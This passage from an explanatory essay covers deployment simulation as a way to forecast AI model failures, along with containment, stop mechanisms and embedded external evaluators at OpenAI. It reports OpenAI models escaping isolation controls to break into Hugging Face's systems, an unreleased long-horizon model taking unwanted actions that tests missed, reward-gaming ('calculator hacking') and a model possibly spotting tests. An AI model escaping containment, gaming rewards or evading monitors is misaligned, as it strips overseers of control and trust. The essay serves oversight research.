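OpenAI's forecasts based on its own recent conversations were more accurate than those based on WildChat, the public collection. An outsider who wants the best forecast therefore needs the developer's cooperation, even if she is checking the developer's work.

Privacy is a good reason not to hand over the logs. Even with names removed, a description of a rare illness and a small town can be enough to identify someone. OpenAI removed identifying details and still published only totals and statistical comparisons.

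Removing details also limits what a replica can measure. If the software deletes every phone number, the developer can't use those conversations to measure how often the new model would repeat a user's number to the wrong person. She would have to add made-up numbers, and an obviously fake one could reveal to the model that the conversation is a test.

As a compromise, an auditor could send the developer her own grader and a rule for picking conversations at random, and receive only the counts. This protects users' privacy, but she has to trust the developer to run the grader on the full set of logs. She could check that more easily if she worked inside the company.

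### Keeping a replica contained

A replica made from a snapshot can run on computers with no outside connection, but a digital twin needs a continuous supply of data from the live service. Singh and colleagues warn that such connections give attackers more ways to break in. A developer can reduce this risk by letting data flow only into the twin and having a person carry the results back. Even then, the incoming data can contain secrets. If a user pasted a password into a conversation, an agent in the twin could use it to log in to a real account unless the developer had removed the password or blocked the twin's access to outside networks.

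The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems had got past controls meant to isolate them, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

OpenAI has since tightened its containment. It now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). For research jobs, a mechanism can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A stop mechanism has to work even when the system it controls has failed. In Singh and colleagues' example, a stop command is useless if it has to wait in the same blocked queue as the robot's other commands. A developer should therefore test the stop both when the replica is running normally and when it is jammed.

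### Evaluators inside the company

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model is too late, because some of the most serious risks arise while staff are using it internally.

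Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its access to OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, along with safety-case documents, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the full chains of thought of a handful of models. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce for its work.

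OpenAI keeps a lot of control under these terms. It approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

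OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Knowing what an evaluator wasn't allowed to see is still useful, because a reader applying the weakest-link rule could then mark the affected supports as unknown instead of guessing.

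Transluce's announcement doesn't mention deployment simulation, but an evaluator with this kind of access could check it without taking any conversations off-site. She could choose the random sample, run her own grader on both the simulated and the real replies, and keep a copy of the forecast until the outcome was known.

### How OpenAI uses replays in its decisions

OpenAI has used a kind of replica to help decide whether to restore access to a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model, built to work alone for long periods, that took unwanted actions while staff were using it. The company's existing tests had missed these failures. It paused access, improved the model and added a monitor that watches a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then rebuilt a small set of the situations in which the model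 had misbehaved and reran them with the new safeguards.

The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had not seen the model seriously circumvent the safeguards.

This is a reasonable use of a replay, because the question was whether the safeguards would catch known failures. It is weaker evidence about new failures, since OpenAI had studied the known ones while designing its improvements. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed, and it warns that the model won't necessarily repeat the same action, partly because the reconstructions are imperfect. A run without a failure could therefore mean that the model was now safe or that the replica had left out whatever triggered the failure. The continued monitoring after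 access returned was probably more informative than the replay.

By late 2026, OpenAI had made such evidence part of a wider process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. *How we measure alignment*, published by OpenAI on 3 December, lists deployment simulation as one of several measures, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing. Using simulation alongside other measures seems right, given its record.

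OpenAI also wants developers to write safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The company doesn't yet expect the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A replica's forecast could support one step of a safety case, such as the claim that a known fault will stay below a certain rate. The case would still need other evidence about faults that past conversations can't trigger.

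### Is a flawed forecast better than none?

Developers release models whether or not they have good forecasts. The best argument for using an imperfect replica is that it improves on the tests they would otherwise depend on, which often don't show how common a fault will be. Everyone can also see when a forecast was wrong. If a developer forecasts 4 harmful replies per 100,000 and the true rate is 40, she learns that her replica is off by a factor of ten and can allow for such errors next time. A 12% failure rate on a set of difficult prompts can't be checked this way, because nothing that happens after release contradicts it.

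The opposing worry is that people will trust a realistic replica too much. Singh and colleagues list "false confidence" among the ways digital twins fail. A figure per 100,000 replies, based on real users' messages, looks like a measurement of ordinary use, whereas few people would mistake a failure rate on difficult prompts for the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 looked like such a measurement but was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size currently limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

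How much evidence a replica needs depends largely on what the developer does with its forecast. If the forecast shows a problem, she can quickly check the flagged replies, and a false alarm might cause a short delay. If it shows no problem and she releases the model to everyone at once or cuts back on monitoring, an error could harm many people before she notices. The evidence so far is good enough to use replicas to look for problems, but not to justify releasing a model to everyone at once or monitoring it less. This limit makes replicas less attractive to developers, because they add work without replacing any. After a few accurate forecasts, a developer may be tempted to relax other checks, even though she has little evidence about how the replica will handle a very different model.
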